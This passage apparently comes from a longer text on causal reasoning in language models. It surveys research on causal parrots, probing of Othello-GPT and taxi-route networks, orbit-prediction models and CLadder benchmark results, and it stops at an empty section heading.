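Zečević and colleagues accept that language models can give correct causal answers this way, but deny that doing so makes the models causal. They conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly only because the fact appeared in its training data and reciting it was the best way to lower the training loss. They call such models causal parrots. Their main example is that temperature falls with altitude. A scientist can infer this from measurements in many cities and mountain ranges, and a model can pick it up from an encyclopedia. They hold that only learning from the measurements can count as understanding. A model that takes its facts from articles will also take in their errors, which would explain why only some of its answers are right.

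One of their experiments illustrates recitation. The researchers took 16,567 cause-and-effect pairs from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and wrote each as a sentence in five different wordings. They also wrote versions with cause and effect swapped. An OpenAI model converted every sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences with similar meanings. To answer a causal question, the researchers looked up the most similar sentence in the collection and answered yes if it was an original and no if it was reversed. On whether driving style affects the remaining fuel, this method gave the right answer for four of the five wordings, because the database included pairs such as driving and lack of fuel. For the wording with "causes", it gave the wrong answer because the most similar sentence was the reversed one, which said that lack of fuel causes driving.

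That method is designed to recite, but a language model need not work the same way. In a test from the same study, GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about short causal chains involving invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. This suggests that it was not reciting, since nobody had written about the effects of a Quab. Zečević and colleagues could reply that the training text contains many arguments of the form "A causes B and B causes C, so A causes C". But a model that can apply this form to new causes has learned a rule of causal inference, which goes beyond recitation. The result counts against the conjecture if "fact" means a particular causal statement, but if "fact" includes every general pattern in the text, the conjecture is nearly impossible to refute.

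The researchers acknowledge that they left much untested. A proof would require tracing each correct answer to statements in the training data and showing that reciting them was the best way to reduce the loss, and they consider both tasks close to infeasible. They also note that people asked about altitude and temperature usually recall the fact too, without looking at any data. Similarly, hardly anyone who knows that smoking causes cancer has run a trial. Learning a causal fact from someone else therefore doesn't rule out understanding it, though whether a learner understands it depends largely on what they can do with it afterwards.

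Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, suggest a way to use causal facts without asking the model to put them together. They consider a model that reads which variables go together and has to judge whether a causal diagram follows. When two diagrams lead to nearly identical descriptions, they prove that the gap between the model's scores for the two can be no larger than

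B × κ × √(2δ)

Here δ measures how much the two cases differ in the model's internal representation, and B and κ are limits on the size of the model's internal quantities. The gap shrinks towards zero as the cases become more alike, which tends to happen as the number of variables grows. The proof covers fine-tuning and examples in the prompt, but it assumes that training hardly changes the features the network uses, which may not be true of large models.

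In their alternative, the language model answers only narrow questions, such as whether one variable would change if somebody set another, and a separate program keeps a probability for each diagram. Suppose the lights model and the pedal model start out equally likely, and the language model is right nine times in ten. The program queries it on whether the car would slow if a mechanic switched on the lights, and it answers no. The pedal model's probability rises to 0.9. A second "no" would raise it to 0.99 if the two answers were independent, but both come from training on the same manuals, so the second will mostly repeat the first. The guarantee that the program finds the right diagram also assumes that the language model is right more often than not. That is a safe assumption for brake lights, which the manuals cover, but there may be no basis for it when nobody has described the mechanism.

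### Learning from other people's experiments

A reader can also learn how to discover causes. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, compare this to becoming a scientist by reading about past experiments and then doing new ones. They point out that passive learning is not the same as learning from observational data, since the results of an experiment are still experimental data when somebody else reads them.

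To test the idea, they built a simple world of five variables, A to E. In every episode, the software generated a new causal diagram connecting them, with new connection strengths and amounts of random noise. An expert program spent the first five steps setting each variable in turn and observing what changed. It then received the goal of making one variable as large as possible and chose the best action given what it had found. A network learned only by predicting the expert's actions from recorded episodes, which is the same behavioural cloning that went wrong in the dashboard light example.

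The researchers trained the network on recordings from 1,277 different structures, leaving out any in which D influenced E, even indirectly. In the tests, D was either the strongest influence on E or lay on the path from the strongest influence to E. The trained network experimented, discovered the connection and used it, earning close to the highest possible reward. A network that had only memorised which variables affect which would never have set D to raise E. The trained network's choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched simpler strategies, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or acting on the variable most correlated with the goal.

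Three follow-up experiments show what this depended on:

- **Acting at test time.** Networks that could only watch the variables, in training and in testing, did much worse than networks that could set them.
- **Variety in training.** With 428 structures in the recordings instead of 1,277, the network generalised less well to the new diagrams. With 195 it did poorly.
- **Similar mechanisms.** Networks trained on purely linear effects still earned over 75% of the best possible reward when the effects became nonlinear.

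The study also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. In a game described in words, one feature of an object (its colour, shape or texture) earned a reward. The model could change an object's features to find out which one. It saw four worked examples in which only two of the features ever mattered, then played a game in which the third did. It could succeed only when the examples included explanations of what each experiment had shown. A network trained on a visual version of the game needed explanations even more. In its training data, the rewarded object stood out in colour, shape and texture at once, so the network could not tell from the data which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations about shape went on to choose by shape.

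These results are a serious problem for the claim that a passive learner can only repeat causal facts, because no recording contained the connection from D to E. They do not contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, since the data included the expert's interventions and the network performed its own when given a new diagram. The conditions were also favorable. Every variable was visible, the expert never made a mistake, and setting a variable to the wrong value had no penalty. Someone tracing an electrical fault in a parked car can likewise disconnect one wire at a time, but a driver in a skid can't try each control in turn.

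### Words that make a difference

Pietsch argues that ordinary pre-training already resembles the experimental method. His account relies on the method of difference, which John Stuart Mill and others described. Someone who wants to find out which switch controls a ceiling light can flip one switch and leave the others alone. If the light changes, that switch makes a difference to it. In a language model, the earlier tokens and their positions correspond to the switches, and the next token corresponds to the light. "Hund" is the likely continuation of a sentence about translating "dog" into German, and changing either "dog" or "German" would make it unlikely. Training on many varied texts lets the network learn which words matter in which contexts.

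The way developers prepare training text fits this account. They usually delete repeated sentences, and Pietsch cites research in which doing so sped up training and improved the models. If a network learned mainly by counting repetitions, deleting them should have made the models worse.

The method of difference requires everything else that might matter to stay the same between the cases compared, as it does when someone flips only one switch. Text rarely satisfies this condition, and neither does the camera's footage, in which a car with its lights on slows and a car with its lights off doesn't. The pedal also differed between the two cases, but nobody recorded it. Because the lights are the only recorded difference, someone applying the method would wrongly conclude that they are a cause of the slowing.

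Varied text helps here, as Pietsch would expect. A large collection of writing about cars includes mechanics testing brake-light bulbs on stationary cars and drivers slowing down on a hill without braking. Such passages break the perfect correlation between brake lights and slowing. Many of them help because they report what happened when somebody intervened.

A difference between words may also not correspond to any cause in the world. A text that spells the word "tyre" is more likely to continue with "boot" than with "trunk", because its author is probably British, but changing the spelling to "tire" would not change what the author calls the luggage compartment. Pietsch allows for this when he limits his claim about the world to well-chosen training texts. The method of difference explains how a network could learn which words matter for prediction. The network can learn what matters on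 the road this way only if the writers connected their words to causes correctly.

### What testimony can supply

We can learn from written testimony about any mechanism that somebody has understood and described, for the conditions the description covers. That includes most of what a learner studies for the theory test, and the answers to many questions about what would happen if someone intervened. A model trained on the manuals can know that brake lights don't slow cars, and it can know this on the same basis as most drivers, who have never tried switching the lights on by hand.

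Written advice often leaves out the conditions it depends on. In older manuals, the advice for braking on ice was to pump the pedal, so that locked wheels could turn again and the car could steer. Anti-lock brakes do this automatically, and pumping the pedal interferes with them. A model trained on old and new manuals will choose correctly between their instructions if it connects each one to the kind of brakes it was written for, which is easier when the manual includes the reason for pumping. No manual can show that a particular car has a faulty sensor. Someone has to inspect the car, although a model could use the result once it was written down.

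New combinations are harder, because separate reports about two causes do not determine what the causes do together. Suppose one test finds that worn tyres lengthen the stopping distance by 5% on a dry road, and another finds that water lengthens it by 40% for new tyres. Multiplying the two effects gives a 47% increase for worn tyres on a wet road. The true figure could be far higher, since the grooves in a tyre clear water and worn tyres have hardly any left. A reader could not infer this from the two test results alone, but one who was also told what the grooves are for could see that 47% was too low, even if only a further test could give the right number.

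Skill is the part of driving that text conveys worst. In a car with a manual gearbox, the driver has to find the biting point, the height of the clutch pedal at which the engine begins to move the car. This height varies between cars and changes as the clutch wears, so no book can give it. A book can explain how to find it, by raising the pedal slowly until the engine note drops and the front of the car lifts slightly. These instructions describe an experiment of the kind that the networks of Lampinen and colleagues learned to carry out from recordings. Reading them teaches a system how to look for the biting point, but not where it is in the car it has to drive.

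## What tests have found inside models trained to predict sequences

Nobody can fully check what a language model has learned about roads from driving manuals, because there is no complete list of what is true of roads. Researchers have therefore trained networks on sequences from much smaller worlds whose rules they know exactly, such as the moves of a board game, the turns of a taxi or the positions of a planet. They can then check what the network has learned against those rules.

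People who report a "world model" inside such a network may mean one of three things. The weakest is that the network represents the current state, such as which junction the taxi has reached. A stronger one is that the network uses this representation, so that changing it would change the next turn. The strongest is that the network represents the rules of change, meaning where each possible turn leads from each junction. Only a network that represents these rules has a causal model, because the effect of an action depends on them. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) uses "world model" to mean a representation from which one can reconstruct the state.

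### Reading a board from a list of moves

In the game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore determines what is on the board, but working it out takes effort because a disc may change colour several times.

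In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are full from the start. One version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. Nothing in the data described a board, colours or rules. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

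To find out what the network had learned, the researchers trained probes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from a network's internal numbers, in this case whether a given square is black, white or empty. The network stays fixed while the probe is trained. At the best layer, the probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe was wrong about a quarter of them when applied to an untrained network, so the probe alone could not account for the low error rate.

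These probes were themselves small neural networks. A linear probe, which can only weight the numbers and add them up, was wrong more than 20% of the time. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that this was because the network encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With those labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy. This encoding makes sense because the rules are the same for both colours, but a probe can detect an encoding only if its designers think to test for it.

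A successful probe shows that the information is present. To test whether the network uses it, Li and colleagues edited the internal numbers until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then checked whether the predicted moves fitted the altered board. They counted both missing legal moves and included illegal moves as errors. Across 1,000 positions, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. They worked just as well on boards that no legal game can produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding the direction that their linear probe associated with "mine" or "yours".

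These experiments show that Othello-GPT represents the state of the board and uses it. Other models also learn to represent the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

### One rule or hundreds

It is less clear whether Othello-GPT represents the rules for how a move changes the board. Nanda and colleagues found that it encodes which discs each move flips. When they removed this "flipped" signal for one disc, the predictions mostly shifted to fit a board where that disc had not flipped. The network therefore computes something about a move's effect.

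The network appears to do this with a great many local rules, whereas the rulebook covers every line with one sentence. In 2024, researchers who examined the network's internals found a neuron that responds when a player has just moved to A4 and discs already occupy B4 and C4. The neuron then pushes the network towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is right if the discs in between have just flipped, but wrong in other cases, which later parts of the network usually correct. The neuron's rule works only in that corner of the board. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a compact rule, but their best guess was that it uses a bag of heuristics.

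A person following a game updates the board after every move. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't carry out up to 60 updates one after another and may have to combine evidence from many moves at once. Late in a game, it often computes which moves are legal before it has computed the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough by then, because most of the remaining empty squares are legal. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions at that stage, so any such rules work alongside it.

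Chawla and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of ordinary Othello and variants with different rules. In one variant, only the two outermost trapped discs flip, and in another, trapped discs disappear. The same opening moves can therefore lead to different boards. The networks represented the board in much the same way for both games in a mixture, and a direction learned from one game could be used to edit the represented board in the other. The researchers also found a signal in the middle layers that indicated which game was being played. By changing it, they could control which rules the network applied to an opening that was legal in both games.

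Switching the rules resembles the earlier windscreen coating example more than flipping a disc does, because it changes the mechanism and not just the state. But the networks had trained on 20 million games under each set of rules, so they only had to choose between two familiar mechanisms, which is much easier than working out the consequences of a new one.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reported a less favourable result. It searched for legal move sequences that would lead board-game models to make illegal moves, and found them for every model, whatever the training method. Some of these models had looked reliable before the search. The board state that probes recovered also seemed mostly unrelated to the moves the models generated. This is hard to reconcile with the edits to Othello-GPT, and suggests that researchers have to test each model separately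 to see whether it uses the board state that probes recover.

### Taxi routes and the missing map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network could learn the street map of Manhattan from directions alone. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and used software to generate routes between them. Each training sequence began with the origin and destination, followed by the direction of each turn, such as north, north-east or west. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

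Three networks were trained on routes through a city: one on the shortest routes, one on the shortest routes after street lengths were randomly altered to imitate traffic, and one on random routes. All three proposed a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. A linear probe could read the current intersection from their internal numbers in 91% to 99% of cases. The network trained on unaltered shortest routes also found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

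Vafa and colleagues argue that a high share of legal next moves is weak evidence. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the game, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. One has to look at longer sequences of moves, in which a column eventually fills up, to detect that the program isn't tracking the game.

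They designed two tests on this principle. Both compare the continuations that the network "accepts", meaning those in which it gives every turn a probability above 1%. Sequence compression takes two different routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. The same turns are possible after both, so the network should accept the same continuations. Sequence distinction takes routes that end in different places or have different destinations. Some continuation must then be legal after one route but not the other, and the network should accept it only where it is legal. Precision is the share of differences between the accepted continuations that are real, and recall is the share of real differences that appear among the accepted continuations.

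They also forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, the software replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one, and the network had to continue from there.

| | Shortest routes | Altered street lengths | Random wanderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
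| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of detour per turn | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes used in training average about 40 tokens, so at a 1% detour rate roughly a third of such rides would meet at least one detour. Roughly a third failed, so a single detour was apparently enough to ruin most of the rides that met one. The network could plan an excellent route but had learned little about the streets beside it, much as a behavioural clone of a good driver has few examples of recovering from a mistake.

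The network trained on random walks did much better, but the map reconstructed from its routes still looked wrong. Vafa and colleagues had it generate routes between 6,400 pairs of places, then wrote a program that fitted the turns to the real intersections and added false streets only when necessary. The resulting map had streets labelled "north-west" that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network made them. Those routes produced a map much closer to the real one.

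Varied training data also mattered in Othello. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on compression and distinction and coped with forced moves, while the version trained on championship games failed. Experts rarely make bad moves, so their games contain few examples of what happens after one.

### A good map and a lost driver

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) re-examine the network trained on random wanderings and argue instead that it has a highly accurate map but sometimes loses track of its position on it. Judged only by its behavior, such a network could look much like one with a bad map.

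They first found a direction in the network's internal numbers for each intersection. Editing the network so that the taxi appeared to be next to its destination usually produced the turn that would complete the ride from there. The reported success rate of 99.3% is generous because it counts every intersection where the edit worked in at least one scene. They also found what they call a goal compass, which encodes the direction to the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but reached distant places less reliably.

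In the most important test, the researchers inserted the signal for one intersection, gave the network a turn and measured which other intersection's signal grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. The only rules of change in this small world are where each turn leads from each intersection, so this is the best evidence in any of these experiments that next-token prediction can produce a causal model, though an incomplete one.

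Beckmann and colleagues trace the errors to the way the network stores the map. It represents each of more than 4,500 intersections as a direction in a 1,600-dimensional space, so the directions overlap. The signal for the true position is usually the strongest. But it weakens on long rides that are still far from their destination, which are very rare in training, and the signal for a wrong intersection can then exceed it. Many of these mix-ups do not cause illegal turns, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal or removed the interference, the probability of an illegal turn fell sharply.

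The compression score reflects how hard the rest of the ride is, as well as whether the network recognises that two routes have reached the same place. The network had both positions right in each of 146 pairs of routes, including the 94 that failed the test. Moving the destination further away while keeping the routes the same lowered the score from 0.983 to 0.167.

The distinction between a bad map and a weak position signal matters more to an engineer, who would fix them in different ways, than to a passenger, whose car can crash if it loses its place even with a good map. The detailed analysis covers only the network that had coped best with detours. It doesn't show that the networks trained on shortest routes also had a good map, and their collapse after so few detours suggests they didn't.

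Other researchers have tried to improve the map through training. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), training a network to predict several tokens at once improved its compression score on the taxi routes. An additional method raised the score further and made the network more robust to detours. Teoh and colleagues, whose networks also predict their own next internal state, explain why ordinary training may fall short. A transformer, the usual design of a language model, can access any earlier token directly, so it doesn't need to keep a compact summary of where it is. They prove that a network that perfectly predicts both the next token and its own next state must have such a summary, containing all the information from earlier tokens that helps predict later ones.

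### Planets without gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which predicted their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, in which the force weakens with the square of the distance. The same law also explained falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

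The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and turned the positions into 20 billion tokens. A network with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next positions, explaining more than 99.99% of the variation in solar systems it had not seen. To test what the network had learned, they developed the inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the data allow several. The probe is based on the idea that a network that has learned the true state of a world should generalise from that state when given a new task.

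The method is easiest to follow in Othello, where the state is the board:

1. Invent a task that depends only on the board. For example, toss a coin for each possible board and give every list of moves that leads to it the label 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on a small sample of labelled lists, typically 100.
3. Have the fine-tuned copy guess labels for other lists.
4. Go back to the original network and repeat the process with new labels, 100 times in all.
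5. Check which lists tend to get the same guess. Two lists that lead to the same board should nearly always agree, while two that lead to different boards should often disagree.

The labels are arbitrary, so there is no right answer for a board that the sample left out. The probe measures how the network groups its inputs. In the simplest case, it gives two scores before rescaling:

respecting state = P(same guess | same state)

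distinguishing state = 1 − P(same guess | different states)

Because a planet's state (masses, relative positions and velocities) varies continuously, the researchers used numerical tasks for orbits and compared the network with a simple learner that received the true state. The network often made similar predictions for planets in very different states, and different predictions for planets in similar states.

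Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to output the force on a planet. Its predictions were poor, even for our own solar system. They then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its outputs followed. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, and did not include distance. When applied to the outputs of a learner with access to the true state, the search found Newton's law every time. The researchers conclude that the network had learned separate heuristics for separate tasks.

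In Othello, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. Next-token prediction rewards that grouping, and Beckmann and colleagues found something similar in the taxi network. But the failure to generalise from the full board was only partial, because training on game moves had still taught the networks useful things about the board. After that training, a transformer learned to judge which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch.

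### Two replies about gravity

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that a test that relies on fine-tuning may destroy what it is meant to measure, because fine-tuning changes the network. They repeated the orbit experiment but kept the network fixed and read the force from it with a linear probe. On unfamiliar systems, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. The fine-tuning data contained stars of only one mass, and fine-tuning had partly erased the network's representations of speed and distance.

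In a supernova simulation, fine-tuning had the opposite effect. The original network predicted the explosion badly, and the fixed probe found little useful information in it. After fine-tuning, the network appeared to represent the energy fairly well, but it had probably learned this from the test itself. Because fine-tuning can hide knowledge or create it, a bad result for the orbit network is weaker evidence of missing knowledge than it first seemed.

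However, the probe's success doesn't show that the network uses forces to predict orbits. Internò and colleagues did not edit the force signal to see whether the predicted orbit changed. The formula they recovered from the probe contained the correct inverse-square term, but it also contained other terms.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason for caution by examining why the network in the orbit study missed gravity. One cause was that the study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated neighbouring bins as unrelated tokens, so the network had to learn from data which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not compute the force. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added random noise during training so that small errors would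 not build up.

These networks predicted orbits well, but what they represented depended on how many past positions they received as input. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force only approximately. With two positions, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly and the dimensions only approximately. Probes recovered force from the 100-position networks about as well as in the experiment by Internò and colleagues, or slightly better. A probe result of that quality is therefore compatible with a network that mainly fits ellipses.

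A little physics explains the difference. If r(t) is the planet's position and a(t) its acceleration, then over a short interval Δt

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The last two positions supply the first two terms. Only the acceleration is missing, and gravity determines it, so a network given only two positions has to compute something equivalent to the force. With 100 positions, it could instead fit a curve to them and continue it.

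The curve-fitting networks made better predictions, especially over long periods, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. This counts against the argument that better prediction leads to a truer model. On ordinary orbits, training for accuracy alone would have favoured a model that fits Kepler's curves over one that uses Newton's laws.

The two networks should make different predictions if a passing object knocks the planet onto a new path. Gravity works as before after the knock, so the network that uses two positions needs only two new ones to predict the path. The other network would go on fitting a single ellipse to points from two different orbits. Liu and colleagues expect force-based models to generalise better in this way, but they did not test it. Neither network could predict how a heavier Sun would change the orbit, because the Sun's pull was the same in all the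 training data.

### What carries over to language models

All these networks are small by current standards, and most trained on only one kind of sequence. A language model trains on a huge variety of text, including explanations of gravity and the rules of Othello. It can therefore learn the rules of Othello from a description, whereas Othello-GPT had to infer them from example games. But it is unlikely to devote as much of its capacity to Manhattan as a network trained only on Manhattan routes.

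Causal questions are also easier in these small worlds because there is no hidden factor like the rain in the wiper example. The moves in a game of Othello determine what is on the board, and a taxi's starting point and turns determine where it is. If a sequence shows that a certain turn from a certain junction leads to Broadway, anyone who makes that turn will get to Broadway. A good enough predictor can therefore learn the effects of actions from observation alone. Success in these worlds doesn't show that a network could do the same with records of real traffic, where hidden factors are common.

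Tests on large language models themselves have been limited. In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues also gave eight models logic puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and its compression score was only 0.21. The other models scored between 0.08 and 0.53. Given what Beckmann and colleagues found, a low score need not mean that a model represents the arrangements incorrectly, but it does mean that its answers depend on wording that should be irrelevant.

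In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet and ten values of the force on it, then asked them to fill in about 440 more, without saying in the prompt that the values were forces. Most of the answers were poor, and no model's answers followed Newton's law. The models could surely have stated the law if asked, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. The experiment was small and the models date from 2025, so it is a poor guide to current ones.

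Researchers could use probing and editing to test more directly what a language model has learned about driving. They could look inside the model for a representation of the grip between tyres and road, reduce it, and see how the model's answer for stopping distance changes. If the braking distance grew and the thinking distance stayed the same, the model would be using something like the physical formula. If both grew, it would more likely have learned only that the word "ice" goes with large numbers.

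## How language models answer questions about interventions and what-ifs

Most of the evidence about causal reasoning in large language models comes from asking them questions in words, which researchers can do even with commercial models whose internals are secret. But a model can often get the right answer without reasoning about causes, so a good score is weak evidence of causal reasoning until someone has checked how else the model could have reached its answers.

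### One question and three ways to answer it

In 2023, Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder, a set of 10,112 yes-or-no questions about associations, interventions and counterfactuals. It became one of the most widely used tests of causal reasoning. Each question starts from a causal diagram of true-or-false variables (*RE-IMAGINE*, 2025). A program computes the answer, and a template turns the problem into English.

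One question is about a drug treatment that doctors assign to some patients and not to others. An unrecorded factor may influence both whether patients take the drugs and whether they have freckles. The question gives four figures:

| | Treatment not assigned | Treatment assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with freckles | 30% | 29% |
| Patients who take all assigned drugs | 18% | 59% |

It then asks whether taking all the assigned drugs will increase the chance of freckles. Simply comparing patients who take the drugs with patients who don't could mislead, because the unrecorded factor could play the part that rain played with the wipers. But that factor doesn't affect which patients the doctors choose. Assignment raises the share of patients who take the drugs by 41 percentage points and lowers the share with freckles by one. If assignment affects freckles only through the drugs, and the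 drugs affect everyone alike, the effect of taking them is

(0.29 − 0.30) / (0.59 − 0.18) ≈ −0.024

Taking the drugs lowers the chance of freckles by about 2.4 percentage points, so the answer is no.

Two shortcuts lead to the same answer. One is to say no because drugs rarely cause freckles, as a causal parrot would. The other is to say no because the second number, 29%, is lower than the first. The second shortcut fails on a similar question about whether having a sister increases the chance of low cholesterol. There, assignment raises the share of patients with low cholesterol from 71% to 76% but lowers the share who have a sister from 48% to 8%. The effect is 0.05 / −0.40, or about −0.13, so the answer is again no, even though 76% is higher than 71%.

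CLadder includes questions meant to stop models from using general knowledge as a shortcut. Some replace a variable with an unrelated one, such as the full moon, and others use invented words such as "zory" and "gwet".

In early tests, as Vamosi (2025) recounts in *CRAwDAD*, GPT-4 answered only 62% of the questions correctly, when guessing would give 50%. A prompt that led it through a formal causal analysis raised this to 70%, with 83% on association, 67% on intervention and 62% on counterfactuals. Three trained graduate students scored 94.8% on a sample of 100 questions. Jin and colleagues concluded that language models might still be far from reasoning reliably about causes, although some researchers took GPT-4's lead over smaller models as a sign that the ability was emerging as models grew.

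Newer models now match the graduate students. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used CLadder's program to generate 9,866 new questions for *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 94.7% of them correctly when it could reason step by step, and 81.4% when it could not. Two studies from 2026 help show whether scores like these come from causal reasoning or from the shortcuts.

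### Replacing the familiar names

Someone could rename the variables in the wiper example to X1 (running wipers), X2 (rain) and X3 (a crash) without changing any of the numbers. Anyone working from the diagram and the numbers would still give the same answer, but anyone who had relied on remembering that manuals recommend wipers would have to guess.

Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, applied this renaming test to 1,500 CLadder questions that use everyday variables. Five small models, with between 3.8 and 14 billion parameters, got these average scores:

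| Kind of question | Original names | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| Intervention | 61.8% | 54.2% |
| Counterfactual | 56.0% | 53.4% |

The largest drop, from 72% to 61%, was on questions that ask directly whether doing one thing makes another more likely. Text often states causal claims in this form, for example that smoking causes cancer. The change also varied by topic, with scores falling 21 percentage points on a story about vaccines and 12 on one about smoking, but rising nine on one about water. These results fit the idea that the models were partly answering from familiar associations between words.

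Yu and Zhou argue that renaming can't simply have made the questions harder, because scores on association questions did not fall. But the models were already close to guessing on those questions, so their scores could hardly fall. The same problem affects a check on CLadder's invented-word questions, where renaming made no difference on average. One of the five models answered "no" to every intervention question in that set, and another answered "yes" to 92% of them.

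Larger models did not escape the effect. Yu and Zhou also tested nine models with at least 70 billion parameters, and used two other tests, CRASS and e-CARE, which ask multiple-choice questions about everyday causes:

| Test | Small models, before and after renaming | Large models, before and after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| CLadder, intervention | 61.8% → 54.2% | 64.2% → 57.5% |
| CRASS | 74.8% → 47.8% | 91.6% → 62.0% |
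| e-CARE | 68.3% → 57.2% | 81.1% → 63.0% |

The bigger drops on CRASS and e-CARE are weaker evidence than they look. CLadder supplies a diagram and figures, but CRASS and e-CARE questions require knowledge of how the world works, and the software replaced every noun in them. For example, a question might begin "The lorry skidded on the ice" and ask what would have happened if the council had spread grit. With placeholders, it begins "The X1 skidded on the X2" and asks what would have happened if the X3 had spread X4. Nobody can answer that reliably, because the answer depends on what grit does to ice. A drop on these tests shows that the model was using knowledge about the things named, as a good causal reasoner should.

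Renaming sometimes damaged the CLadder questions too. One compares people who drink coffee with people who don't, and asks whether drinking coffee increases the chance of an alarm ringing. The software replaced "drinking" with "X2" but left "drink" unchanged, so the new version asks about the effect of "X2 coffee", and the reader has to work out that X2 means drinking. Yu and Zhou acknowledge that some phrases became ungrammatical, but they don't think this explains the results.

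A more serious limitation is that the large models had to reply with the answer alone, without writing out a calculation like the one about freckles. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, lost only 3.2 points on CLadder's intervention questions and about 15 on each of the other tests. This suggests that reasoning reduces the dependence on familiar words, although about a fifth of the model's outputs contained no usable answer.

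The results for GPT-5.5 support the same conclusion. Clarke and colleagues report that, with reasoning, it scored 94.1% on CLadder's invented-word questions and 94.2% on the easy ones. It scored 94.5% on questions in which the causes have the opposite of their usual effects. Those questions resemble the windscreen coating example, because a model that relied on what people usually write would tend to get them wrong.

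### What a drop can show

Even a clean drop in accuracy on unfamiliar wording would show that familiar wording helps a language model, not that the model has no causal model. People need that help too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes models that can tell which way someone north of Chicago faces after turning around, but fail when the person is north of a painting. People made similar mistakes. The study points out that treating such mistakes as proof that models don't really reason would mean concluding the same about people.

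*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) asked models to make the same causal judgments that people had made in an earlier experiment, then replaced the variable names with strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig". Only the models did the version with the strings, so the comparison doesn't show how much worse people would do with renamed variables.

A system can have an ability and still use it less reliably when the notation is strange. *Vernier* (2026) cites a study in which renaming variables lowered models' scores on mathematical reasoning by several points, but hardly anyone would now conclude from this that language models cannot do mathematics.

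A model may also represent a causal relation correctly but answer questions about it wrongly. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) used probes, like those that recovered the Othello board, to read the direction of a causal relation from a model's internal numbers. The probes could recover directions that the model's yes-or-no answers did not reflect, though the model may not use this information. The researchers varied the causal vocabulary to check that the probes were not just detecting words such as "cause".

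### Patterns left by the question generator

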